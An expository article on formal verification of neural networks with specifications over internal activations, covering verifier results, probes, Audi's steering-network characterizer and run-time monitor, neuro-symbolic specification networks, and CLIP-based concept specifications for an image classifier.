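# Formal specifications over a neural network's internal activations

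## Formal verification, probes and properties stated over activations

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network has a precisely stated property for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone has tried. The precise statement is a specification, and the program that looks for the proof is a verifier. Most specifications constrain a network's inputs and outputs, but some constrain its activations, which are the values at an internal layer for a given input. Papers also call these hidden states or embeddings. Simple calculations on activations can often detect whether an input contains some concept, such as a curved road or a harmful request. An activation-level specification uses such a calculation in place of a definition of the concept. Researchers can then state, and sometimes prove, properties that nobody knows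 how to write in terms of the raw input, but the result depends on how well the calculation detects the concept.

### What a verifier decides

A verification query consists of a network f, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) express the property as a requirement that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. P usually defines a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The verifier either finds a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or shows that none exists. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) state the same problem in negative form, asking whether any input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets an unsafe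 output condition. Verification tools also take queries in this form.

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angles and the speeds, and scores five possible advisories, one of which is "clear of conflict". Property 3 of the benchmark requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In a query, this property becomes an interval for each measurement and an inequality between outputs.

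A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. A sound verifier that is incomplete may fail to prove a true property, but any proof it does find is still valid, as *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) stresses.

Incompleteness comes from approximation. The method that takes the least compute, bound propagation, starts from an interval for each input and computes, layer by layer, intervals that contain every value the neurons can take. These intervals are usually too wide. If the output interval still satisfies Q, the property holds; if not, the result is inconclusive. A complete method can then split the region into pieces and bound each one separately (branch and bound) until it proves the property for every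 piece or finds a counterexample. The general problem is NP-hard, so splitting can take very long, and a complete method may not finish within a time limit. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in both 2025 and 2026, on 60,000 queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it left 2,994 undecided.

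Even when a verification algorithm is sound, the software that implements it can give wrong results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN against 3,164 solved queries, 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, and none for five of the thirteen entrants. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed when the organisers ran them. Rounding is part of the problem. Many proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds when it evaluates the network, so an input very near the boundary can satisfy Q on one machine and violate it on another.

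### The size of network that verifiers handle

In 2019, Qin and colleagues reported that complete methods had not scaled beyond a few thousand parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while incomplete methods had reached several hundred thousand. Current tools handle much larger networks, though parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The table gives the share of queries that α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or by counterexample, in the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The queries differ somewhat between the two years.

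| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved 2025 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

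The largest network, VGGNet16, is fully solved, but some queries remain unsolved for transformers about two thousand times smaller. This is partly because the VGGNet16 benchmark has only 18 queries, some of which let only one pixel vary. The transformers also use attention, whose nonlinearities are harder to bound tightly. Their benchmark's designers removed the images that a simple method could already verify, leaving only harder queries. Even so, these transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on a ten-class image task. Language models are transformers with billions of parameters, so the table gives no evidence that a verifier could handle a whole language model from tokens to output.

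One result from 2026 seems to contradict this. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123, and ACT received no penalty. I would not rely on that figure, if only because the benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

### Why pixels and tokens are the wrong vocabulary

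Property 3 of ACAS Xu is easy to write because engineers chose the inputs, and each input measures something they care about. Cordeiro and colleagues call such properties domain-specific and distinguish them from geometric properties. The main geometric property is robustness, which requires inputs within a distance ε of a given input to produce outputs within a distance δ of its output. For networks that take images or text, people mostly verify geometric properties, largely because these can be stated without describing what the input shows.

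For a network that steers a car, one would want to state the condition "the road bends to the right". Each input number is the brightness of one colour at one position, and no such number, or interval of such numbers, corresponds to a bend. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel without changing the bend. Widening the intervals doesn't help, because a set of pixel intervals that contains both a sunlit and a dim photograph of the same bend also contains every image whose pixel values all lie between theirs, and some of those images show a straight road. A formula that picked out only the right-hand bends, and all of them, would amount to a complete classifier for that condition. Text has the same problem. A person can ask a chatbot whether it is human by typing "is there somebody real on the other end?", and no list of words will anticipate all the variants.

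It is also hard to decide which inputs a specification should cover. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will meet in use, the "data manifold", usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers commonly substitute a union of small regions around the training examples. Proofs over those regions are valid, but they cover only near-copies of known images, not the concept the images share.

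Specifications about meaning are easier to write for a classifier's outputs than for its inputs, because designers have already named the outputs. Qin and colleagues assign a distance d(i,j) to each pair of labels, low for two small mammals and high for unlike things. Their specification requires the expected distance between the true label i and the network's answer, which is the sum over j of d(i,j) times the probability of label j, to stay below a threshold ε. Inputs don't come with named concepts like these, so the names have to be tied to something else, and activations are the obvious candidate.

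### Reading a concept from activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that tests for a concept in h, the vector of activations at one layer. It computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·h + b, and classifies the concept as present when the result exceeds a threshold, often zero. Researchers keep the network fixed, run labelled examples through it, record h for each, and fit w and b so that examples with the concept score high and the others score low.

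A concept direction is a vector v in the same space as the activation vector h. The score is either the dot product v·h or the cosine of the angle between v and h, which ignores the length of h. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over examples that contain the concept and subtract the average over examples that do not. This requires no classifier training, but someone still has to choose the score threshold that separates "present" from "absent".

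A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a small number of active units called features. In the basic design, feature i has the value max(0, e_i·h + c_i), where e_i and c_i are learned, and the rebuilt vector is a sum of learned directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of feature activity. A probe's concept is chosen before training, but an SAE feature is labelled afterwards, by a person or a language model that looks at the inputs on which the feature is most active. The label is a guess that may fit only those inputs.

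For a verifier these readings look much alike. The condition that a basic SAE feature exceeds a threshold t, with t at least zero, is the same as e_i·h + c_i > t. So a probe, a dot product with a direction and an SAE feature all divide activation space with a flat boundary, which is the kind of constraint that verifiers handle best. (The cosine gives a cone instead.)

### Three forms of specification

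Let g be the lower layers of the network, which map an input x to h, and let k be the head, which maps h to the output, so that f(x) = k(g(x)). Let s(h) be a concept score and τ a threshold. An activation-level specification can then take one of these forms:

- A concept score as the condition: for every x in a region X, if s(g(x)) ≥ τ, then Q(f(x)). Example: whenever the probe detects a right-hand bend, the network does not steer left.
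- A bound on a concept score as the conclusion: for every x in X, s(g(x)) ≤ τ, or the reverse inequality. Example: no small change to this image makes the probe detect a pedestrian.
- A region of activations as the domain: for every h in a set R, Q(k(h)). Example: the head flags every activation vector in this region as harmful.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard query language used in the competition, could not express the first two directly. Cordeiro and colleagues list properties of hidden neurons among its limitations. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version that lets a query declare an internal layer and constrain its values. The paper's example has an image input, a hidden layer of 128 values and ten outputs, with one inequality on each. Because the language supports addition and multiplication, it can express a linear probe without extension. The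 user writes a query for a counterexample, in which x lies in X, the probe's score is at least τ, and the output violates Q. If the verifier shows that no input satisfies all three conditions, the property holds.

When a specification is stated over activations, the verifier can skip the lower layers. The safeNLP benchmark skips an entire language model and verifies only a small classifier that takes the model's output vectors. It uses sentences from two datasets, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries. Rewordings of each sentence are run through the language model, and the resulting vectors are enclosed, in 30 dimensions, in the smallest box that holds them all. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box. In 2026 the two leading tools settled all 1,080 such queries within 20 seconds each, with 418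 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Because the verifier doesn't analyze the language model, a counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces. Even when the classifier is proved correct throughout the box, a new rewording of the same question may fall outside it.

Hadad and colleagues use a stricter domain, limited to activations that some input in a given region can produce. They study circuits, parts of a network that supposedly produce some behaviour by themselves. They prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for all values of the remaining activations in that domain. To enforce the restriction, they include a full copy of the network in the verification query and feed its activations to the circuit. This means the verifier has to reason about the whole network again, and their experiments use the small vision models that are standard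 in the verification literature.

### The range of a linear score over a box

When the region is a box and the score is linear, no search is necessary. Suppose each activation h_i lies between l_i and u_i. The coordinates vary independently, so the minimum of w·h + b comes from minimising each term separately: take l_i where w_i is positive and u_i where it is negative. Hence

min (w·h + b) = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b,

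and the maximum has the same form with max in place of min. Both values are exact, because some corner of the box attains each.

For a probe with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0, the score over the box [0,1] × [0,3] has a minimum of 2·0 − 3 = −3 at (0, 3) and a maximum of 2·1 − 0 = 2 at (1, 0). With a threshold of zero, neither "present" nor "absent" holds throughout this box. Over [2,3] × [0,3], the minimum is 4 − 3 = 1, so the probe classifies the concept as present at every point.

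"Exact" here means exact for the box, which may be larger than the set of activations the network can produce. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1 and the lower layers compute h = (x, 3x). The smallest box around these activations is again [0,1] × [0,3], with scores from −3 to 2. The true score is 2x − 3x = −x, which ranges only from −1 to 0. The score is therefore never positive, but the box calculation cannot prove this. Splitting the input range in half, a minimal example of branch and bound, lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1, because the box for x in [0, ½] is [0, ½] × [0, 1.5], with a maximum score of 1, and the maximum for x in [½, 1] is ½. The same formula, applied neuron by neuron, is the basic step of the simplest bound propagation.

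### The proof and the concept link

Whether the proof is sound is a question about mathematics and software with a definite answer, which other people can check by running a second verifier or trying to produce a counterexample. The concept link is a separate claim, that a score computed from activations tracks the concept people mean by its name. No verifier can prove this from the network alone, because what counts as a right-hand bend or a harmful request depends on human judgement. The usual evidence is a test on labelled examples, which gives error rates for inputs like those in the test. The most important of these is often the miss rate, the share of inputs containing the concept that the probe or feature classifies as lacking it.

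A broken link between activations and concept affects each form of specification differently. When the probe's score is the condition, an input that the probe misses fails the condition, so the implication holds trivially, whatever the network does. A sound proof about right-hand bends is therefore compatible with a car that steers left at every bend the probe misses. False alarms matter less because they only make the property harder to prove. When the conclusion is a bound on the score, a proof that the score stays low shows only that the probe doesn't detect the concept, which may still be present. When the domain is a region R, the link depends on how R is chosen, and the guarantee doesn't cover activations that belong to the concept but lie outside R.

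## A trained classifier as the condition in a proof: Audi's steering network

The example of a road that bends to the right comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. Engineers call this direct perception because the network computes a quantity useful for steering without first listing the vehicles and lane markings in the image. Audi's network is a standby for a conventional system that does produce such a list. They wanted to prove that if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left.

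### The input property characterizer

The condition has no formula in terms of pixels, and networks of this kind can have millions of neurons, too many to verify starting from the image. Cheng and colleagues address both problems by attaching a small second network, which they call an input property characterizer, to a layer near the output. People label images by whether the road bends right, and the small network learns to predict the label from that layer's activations. It is a probe, though it need not be linear.

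As before, let g be the lower layers, k the head and h = g(x) the activations for an image x. The characterizer c gives c(h) = 1 when it classifies h as a right-hand bend. The unsafe outputs, here the waypoints far to the left, are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The verifier searches for an image x for which c(g(x)) = 1 and k(g(x)) is unsafe.

That query concerns the classifier's output, not whether the road bends right. To connect the two, Cheng and colleagues assume perfect generalisation, meaning that for every possible input x, c(g(x)) = 1 exactly when the road in x bends right. Training can produce a characterizer that makes no mistakes on the labelled images, which is easy to check. But the assumption also covers every unlabelled image, including arrays of random pixels that show no road, and nobody can check it there. A trained classifier is unlikely to satisfy the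 assumption literally, and the paper later relaxes it.

### Why the proof can ignore the lower layers

The characterizer and the head both take h as input, so the image affects them only through h. By the paper's first lemma, if no vector h in the activation space satisfies c(h) = 1 and makes k(h) unsafe, then no image can produce such a vector, because g maps every image into that space. The verifier therefore has to analyse only c and k, however large the lower layers are.

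The last layers of Audi's network consist of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and batch normalisation, which after training is a fixed scaling and shift. The unsafe outputs also have a linear description, so the query translates into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities with one yes-or-no variable per ReLU that records whether the unit outputs zero. Solvers for such programs give exact answers.

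As in the safeNLP benchmark, a counterexample may be a vector that no input produces, and such vectors are easy to find when the search covers the whole activation space. A second lemma narrows the search to any set S that is certain to contain g(x) for every possible image. Bound propagation from the pixels can compute such a set, and the proof remains sound. This didn't help in practice, because when Cheng and colleagues let each pixel take any value in its range, verification always ended in counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts dismissed as nothing like what a car's camera records.

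### The region built from training activations

They then gave up covering every possible image. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron at the chosen layer. The images came from one segment of the A9, a German motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. The proof covers only the box of activation vectors in which every neuron lies within its recorded range, for example between −0.1 and 0.6.

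The box alone was often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. Suppose, for example, that three training images give two neighbouring neurons, h₁ and h₂, the values (0, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6), that the head outputs h₁ − h₂, and that any output above 0.2 is unsafe. The box [0, 0.5] × [0.1, 0.6] contains the point (0.5, 0.1), where the output is 0.4, so the proof fails. But in the training data h₂ − h₁ always lay between 0 and 0.1. Adding that constraint keeps the output at or below 0, so the proof succeeds.

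A layer of d neurons has only d − 1 such differences, so they take little computation while the car is driving. Comparing neighbours is mostly a convenience, since the order of neurons in a fully connected layer has no meaning and two closely related neurons may be far apart. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a later tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), describes a different remedy, in which an algorithm groups the training activations into clusters and then draws a separate box around each. This leaves out the empty space between clusters, which a single box would include.

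### The run-time monitor

A region built from training data may not contain the activations of a new camera image. Cheng and colleagues therefore require a monitor alongside the proof. The monitor is a program that compares each new activation vector with the recorded limits and raises a warning if it falls outside them. For any image, either the monitor raises a warning or the proved property holds, meaning that if the characterizer detects a right-hand bend, the output is not far left.

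The monitor checks only that the activations lie in the region. If the characterizer misses a bend whose activations are well inside that region, the monitor gives no warning, and the proof guarantees nothing about the output.

Warnings on ordinary images are a practical problem. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested monitors of this family on a laboratory race track, with a network that also outputs waypoints. In the best case, the monitor raised a warning on 0.62% of images taken under normal conditions. At ten images a second, that would be a false warning about every 16 seconds, and Cheng considers a rate of around 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving. His new method calculates, for each training image, how far the activations could move if the input (or an earlier layer) changed by up to a fixed amount, and enlarges the region to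 include those values. The rate of false warnings fell to 0.125%, or one every 80 seconds, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors gave no false warnings but hardly ever gave any warning. Enlarging the region also makes verification harder, because the property must then hold for more activation vectors.

Some warnings come from images of normal driving that the training data lacked. The engineers can then enlarge the region to include such images, but the old proof does not cover the added part. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to reuse part of the old proof. For each layer, that proof includes a set containing every value the layer can produce from the original region. If the values from the enlarged region fall within the old set at some later layer, the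 rest of the proof still applies.

In one example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and the old proof gives an upper bound of 12 for a neuron two layers later. When the upper limit of both inputs rises to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives 12.4, which exceeds the old bound. But that calculation assumes two intermediate neurons can reach their maxima at the same time, which no input makes them do. An exact solver finds that the true maximum is 6.2, so the old proof still works. On a one-tenth-scale vehicle, extending a proof this way took as little as 0.16% of the time needed for the original.

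### Far left, straight ahead and the next lane

Cheng and colleagues proved that, as long as the activations stay in the region, Audi's network never suggests steering to the far left when the characterizer detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in that situation, an error that would also take a car off the road. They suspect that the proof failed because of a flaw in the network itself. That is plausible, but it may instead have failed because the region contains activation vectors that no road image produces. The property they did prove excludes only a gross error, so it can hold throughout the region even if the region contains many such vectors.

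For some concepts, they could not build a usable characterizer. One trained to detect traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They explain this using the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large image to a few numbers gradually discards information those numbers don't depend on. Since the waypoint doesn't depend on cars in the next lane, activations close to the output may contain almost nothing about them.

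If this is right, the method works only for concepts that influence the network's output. One could not use it to prove "if there is a car in the right-hand lane, do not move right" for a network that discards information about that car, although such a network would presumably break the rule. In such cases, Cheng and colleagues suggest looking directly for a counterexample, by collecting more images or making small deliberate changes to existing ones. Attaching the characterizer to an earlier layer might recover the concept, but the verifier would then have to analyse every layer from there to the output.

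### What the 1−γ guarantee means

Cheng and colleagues next ask what remains of the guarantee if the characterizer makes mistakes. They divide all images into four groups and give each group a probability:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer detects a bend | α (caught) | β (false alarm) |
| Characterizer detects no bend | γ (missed) | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the first row. In the second row, images without a bend cannot violate the property, so only the missed bends can, and these have probability γ. The paper concludes that the correctness claim holds with probability 1 − γ. It also requires the network's output to be safe for every training image that shows a bend the characterizer misses. The bound on the probability of a violation doesn't depend on this condition, but without it engineers could report the guarantee while already knowing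 of a violation. The paper gives the four probabilities only as symbols and reports no measured error rates for the right-bend characterizer.

Suppose that 1% of all images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses a tenth of them. Then α = 0.9% of all images, γ = 0.1%, and the guarantee is 99.9%. But the proof is about right-hand bends, and for the tenth that the characterizer misses, there is no proof that the network won't steer far left. The 99.9% is correct for all images, and it is so high mainly because 99% of them show no right-hand bend.

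If the characterizer never detects a bend, the property is trivially true. With 1% of images showing a bend, γ is 1% and the guarantee is still 99%, although the proof covers none of the images with a bend. (Requiring perfect performance on the training images would exclude this characterizer.) The miss rate, γ/(α + γ), is more informative. It is 10% in the first example and 100% in this one.

The value of γ also depends on where the car drives. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for learned components and that researchers should aim for statistical ones. They define a network's error relative to an operational profile, which is the probability of each input occurring in use. If the same characterizer, with the same 10% miss rate,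 is used on a mountain road where 20% of images show a right-hand bend, γ is 2% and the guarantee drops to 98%, though neither network has changed. So γ measured on the A9 applies only to similar driving.

False alarms, which occur with probability β, only make the proof harder, because the verifier must also show that the network doesn't steer far left on straight roads that the characterizer classifies as bends. This unintended requirement could have contributed to the failure to prove that the network never steers straight ahead, because steering straight ahead is correct on those roads, but the verifier would count it as a violation.

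### Specification networks that take the raw image

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, also use a trained classifier as the condition, but theirs is a separate network that takes the same input as the network under verification. They call it a specification network. Their example is a car that must slow down at a stop sign. Let f be the driving network and r a network trained to detect stop signs. In their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL), the property is

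{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← r(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

The first bracket constrains the inputs, here by requiring both networks to receive the same image. The middle part names the outputs, and the last bracket gives the condition they must satisfy. A property can involve any number of networks, and the same network can appear more than once.

To check a property, their tool creates a variable for every neuron in every network and a constraint that fixes its value from the neurons before it. It adds the condition in the first bracket and the negation of the condition in the last, then passes everything to Marabou, an existing verifier, which searches for a counterexample. Xie and colleagues had to extend Marabou to accept several networks at once. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, couldn't express queries over several networks either, so users merged the networks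 into a single file. Version 2.0 makes merging unnecessary. This matters because, as Roy and colleagues point out, the merged file is not the one that runs in the deployed system.

The experiments used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ten classes of German traffic signs. Xie and colleagues tested three properties, repeated the tests with five sets of networks, and varied the thresholds. This produced 2,200 verification tasks, each with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

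| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the specification network detects a class, the main network outputs that class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for all networks |
| If an image resembles the training data, the main network classifies it with high confidence | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Two networks give the same outputs up to a small error | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

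The proved cases account for 50 of the 2,200 tasks. Xie and colleagues did not train the networks to satisfy the properties, and they attribute the proofs to the low resolution of the traffic-sign images, which they had reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. A property could also have been proved because its specification network never detected its sign, which would make the property trivially true, as with the useless characterizer above. The specification networks in these tasks had three hidden layers of five neurons each, and the paper doesn't report how accurately they detected their signs.

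The second property needs a test of whether an image resembles the training data. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and count an image as similar if the reproduction is close. This test serves the same purpose as the region of training activations for Audi's network. When they removed it, the counterexamples for digits often looked like random noise, and none resembled a real digit. With the test, the two examples they show are much more recognisable. However, the test is itself learned and has errors of its own.

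### Shared layers or a separate network

The characterizer for Audi's network depends on the same lower layers as the steering output, so an error in those layers can affect both. Suppose that in fog the lower layers produce the activations for a left-hand bend when the road bends right. The characterizer then detects no right-hand bend, so the property holds trivially even though the head steers left. A separate specification network might still detect the bend, and the verifier could then return the foggy image as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. A separate network can also detect concepts that the main network discards, such as traffic in the next lane.

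This approach scales poorly because the verifier has to analyse both networks in full, starting from the pixels. The largest hidden layers in the experiments had 35 neurons. Cheng and colleagues could work with a network in industrial development because their verifier didn't have to analyse most of it.

Two separately trained networks will also usually disagree on some possible pixel arrays, which may be one reason that counterexamples were so common. The verifier cannot determine which of the two is wrong, but the counterexample is at least an image that a person can look at, whereas for Audi's network it is a vector of activations that may not correspond to any image.

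Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, describe the same ambiguity for the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign. A small change to the image can break the rule because the network no longer outputs "stop sign", or because the classifier for "red" is still positive after the sign has turned grey. They object to separate networks because these need extra training, and propose linear probes attached to several layers of the main network instead. They note that simple visual concepts may be present mainly in earlier layers and fade later on, which fits the experience with adjacent traffic. Their short position paper contains no experiments. They propose searching for violations, which takes less computation than proving that there are none.

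A third way to state a steering property uses a network that generates images. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each camera image to a short vector, and its decoder turns such vectors back into images. They label each vector with the control action recorded for its image and enclose the vectors for left turns in a flat-sided region. The verifier α,β-CROWN then analyses the decoder and the steering network as one network, to check that every vector in the region leads to a left turn. A counterexample can be decoded and viewed as an image. The proof covers a real photograph of a left-hand bend only if the decoder can reproduce it from a vector in the region.

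## Checking an image classifier against concepts described in words

People had to label images for one concept to build the characterizer for Audi's network, and every further concept would need new labels. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) take their concepts from captions instead. Their specifications compare words such as "wheels" and "ears", and they score each word with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They test an image classifier with ten classes, including trucks, cats and ships. A typical property is that if the classifier predicts "truck", "wheels" scores higher than "ears".

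### Concept directions from captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space, here with 512 coordinates. From pairs of images and captions, the encoders learned to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. The measure of similarity between an image vector z and a text vector q is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(z, q) = z·q / (‖z‖ ‖q‖),

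where ‖z‖ is the length of z. This lets CLIP classify images without further training. One writes a caption for each class, such as "An image of a truck", and chooses the class whose caption has the highest cosine with the image. On the test images in this study, CLIP chose the right class 98.79% of the time.

Mangal and colleagues write captions for concepts in the same way. They insert a word such as "metallic" into about 70 templates, ranging from "a photo containing a {} object" to "a blurry photo of a {}", and average the resulting text vectors to get the concept direction. An image's score for the concept is its cosine similarity with that direction. Users don't have to label images, and they can add a concept just by supplying a word for it.

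### The language Con_spec

Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. The first, predict(c), is true if the classifier's top class is c. The second, con₁ > con₂, is true if the first concept has a higher score than the second for the same image. Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not", so the property about trucks becomes

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

Mangal and colleagues regard such properties as a test of whether the classifier predicts a class for the "right" reasons.

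The language has no direct way to state that a concept is present. Instead, hasCon(metallic) means that "metallic" outweighs every other concept on a list. If "wheels" were on that list and "metallic" were on the list for "wheels", no image could satisfy both hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels), because each concept would have to outweigh the other. A specification with both in its condition would then be trivially true. To avoid this, the list in practice contains only concepts irrelevant to the image.

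Con_spec leaves open how to compute a concept's score. A separate function, which the paper calls rep, scores each concept for each image and could be CLIP, a probe or another neural network. Whether a specification is true depends on the classifier, the choice of rep and the set of inputs.

### A map between two activation spaces

The classifier is a ResNet18, a standard image network, with 96.73% accuracy on the test images. Its lower layers g turn an image x into a vector h of 512 activations, and its head, a single linear layer, computes ten class scores from h. Mangal and colleagues translate the ResNet's activations into CLIP's space with an affine map, z = Mh + d, so that a verifier doesn't have to analyse CLIP's image encoder as well as the ResNet. They choose the matrix M and the vector d to minimise the squared distance between the translated vectors and CLIP's own vectors for the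 training images.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues introduced the technique in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023). They found that such maps work surprisingly well even between networks with different architectures and training. They kept the map affine because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the activations. If the map were a deep network, a high score for "wheels" might come from the map's own computation rather than from anything the classifier represents.

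On test images, the map accounts for 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's vectors (an R² of 0.786), so a translated vector can give a different class from CLIP's own. In one example, CLIP correctly classifies a plane, the ResNet classifies it as a ship, and the ResNet's activations, translated into CLIP's space, also give "ship". In another, the ResNet and the translated activations both classify a ship as a frog. Mangal and colleagues present these images as evidence that the alignment isn't faithful, meaning that the translated vector doesn't always equal CLIP's own. For an analysis of the ResNet, though, such differences may be desirable. If an error arises in the ResNet's lower layers, an accurate translation should preserve it. R² doesn't distinguish these preserved errors from errors in the map.

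### From the theorem to a linear program

The class scores and the translated concept scores depend on the image only through h, so the check can skip the lower layers. Let B be a set of images and g(B) the set of their activations. The paper's main theorem is that the whole classifier satisfies a specification on B exactly when the head satisfies it on g(B), with the concept scores computed from h.

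The equivalence is exact because g(B) contains only activations that images in B produce. But when B is the set of images a classifier will meet, g(B) has no usable description, so Mangal and colleagues replace it with a box that encloses activations from known images. As with Audi's network, a proof for the box is valid, but a counterexample may be a vector that no image produces.

To check the property about trucks, they look for the largest violation in the box. Let a_j·h + b_j be the head's score for class j, let [l_i, u_i] be the range of coordinate i, and let q_w and q_e be the concept directions for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1. The program is to maximise ε subject to

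- l_i ≤ h_i ≤ u_i for each of the 512 coordinates,
- (a_truck − a_j)·h + (b_truck − b_j) ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes,
- z = Mh + d,
- z·q_e − z·q_w ≥ ε.

The first line keeps h in the box, the second makes "truck" the top class, and the last requires ears to score ε higher than wheels. If no solution has ε ≥ 0, the property holds throughout the box.

The cosine is not a linear function, because it divides by ‖z‖, which is the square root of a sum of squares. The violation, however, compares two cosines for the same image:

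z·q_e / ‖z‖ > z·q_w / ‖z‖.

Multiplying both sides by ‖z‖, which is positive, leaves z·q_e > z·q_w, which is linear in h. ‖z‖ cancels because the condition compares two concepts. A condition such as "the cosine with wheels is at least 0.3" would keep ‖z‖ and require a different solver. After this multiplication, ε equals ‖z‖ times the difference between the cosines, so a large violation can come from a long vector as well as from a much higher cosine with ears than with wheels.

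All the programs took at most a few seconds to solve because the head is a single linear layer. A head with ReLU units would need one of the slower methods described earlier.

### Regions in which the properties hold

The images come from RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,000 photographs that people labelled for 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings, ears and "wet". Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the class's training images. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks. The ten classes together give 522 comparisons. The researchers tried to verify only those that hold for over 95% of training images.

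They tried three ways of choosing the region for a class:

- a box around the activations of all images that the ResNet assigns to the class, much like the region for Audi's network;
- a box around only those images that it assigns to the class correctly;
- several smaller boxes, each around images that share a pattern of neuron activity (11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars).

The properties held only in small regions. In the two large boxes for trucks, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation and "wheels > coloured eyes" had one of the larger ones. Violations were lower in the small boxes, and different boxes satisfied different properties. Two of the boxes for trucks and one for cars had no violations, but each contains the activations of a single image. A proof over such a box covers one point, so it establishes no more than running the classifier on that image would.

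Violations were also lower in the second kind of box than in the first. Mangal and colleagues attribute this to the classifier being right about the images in the second box. But that box encloses a subset of the first box's images, so it lies inside the first, and its largest violation can't be greater for any classifier. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the classifier relies on better reasons when it is right.

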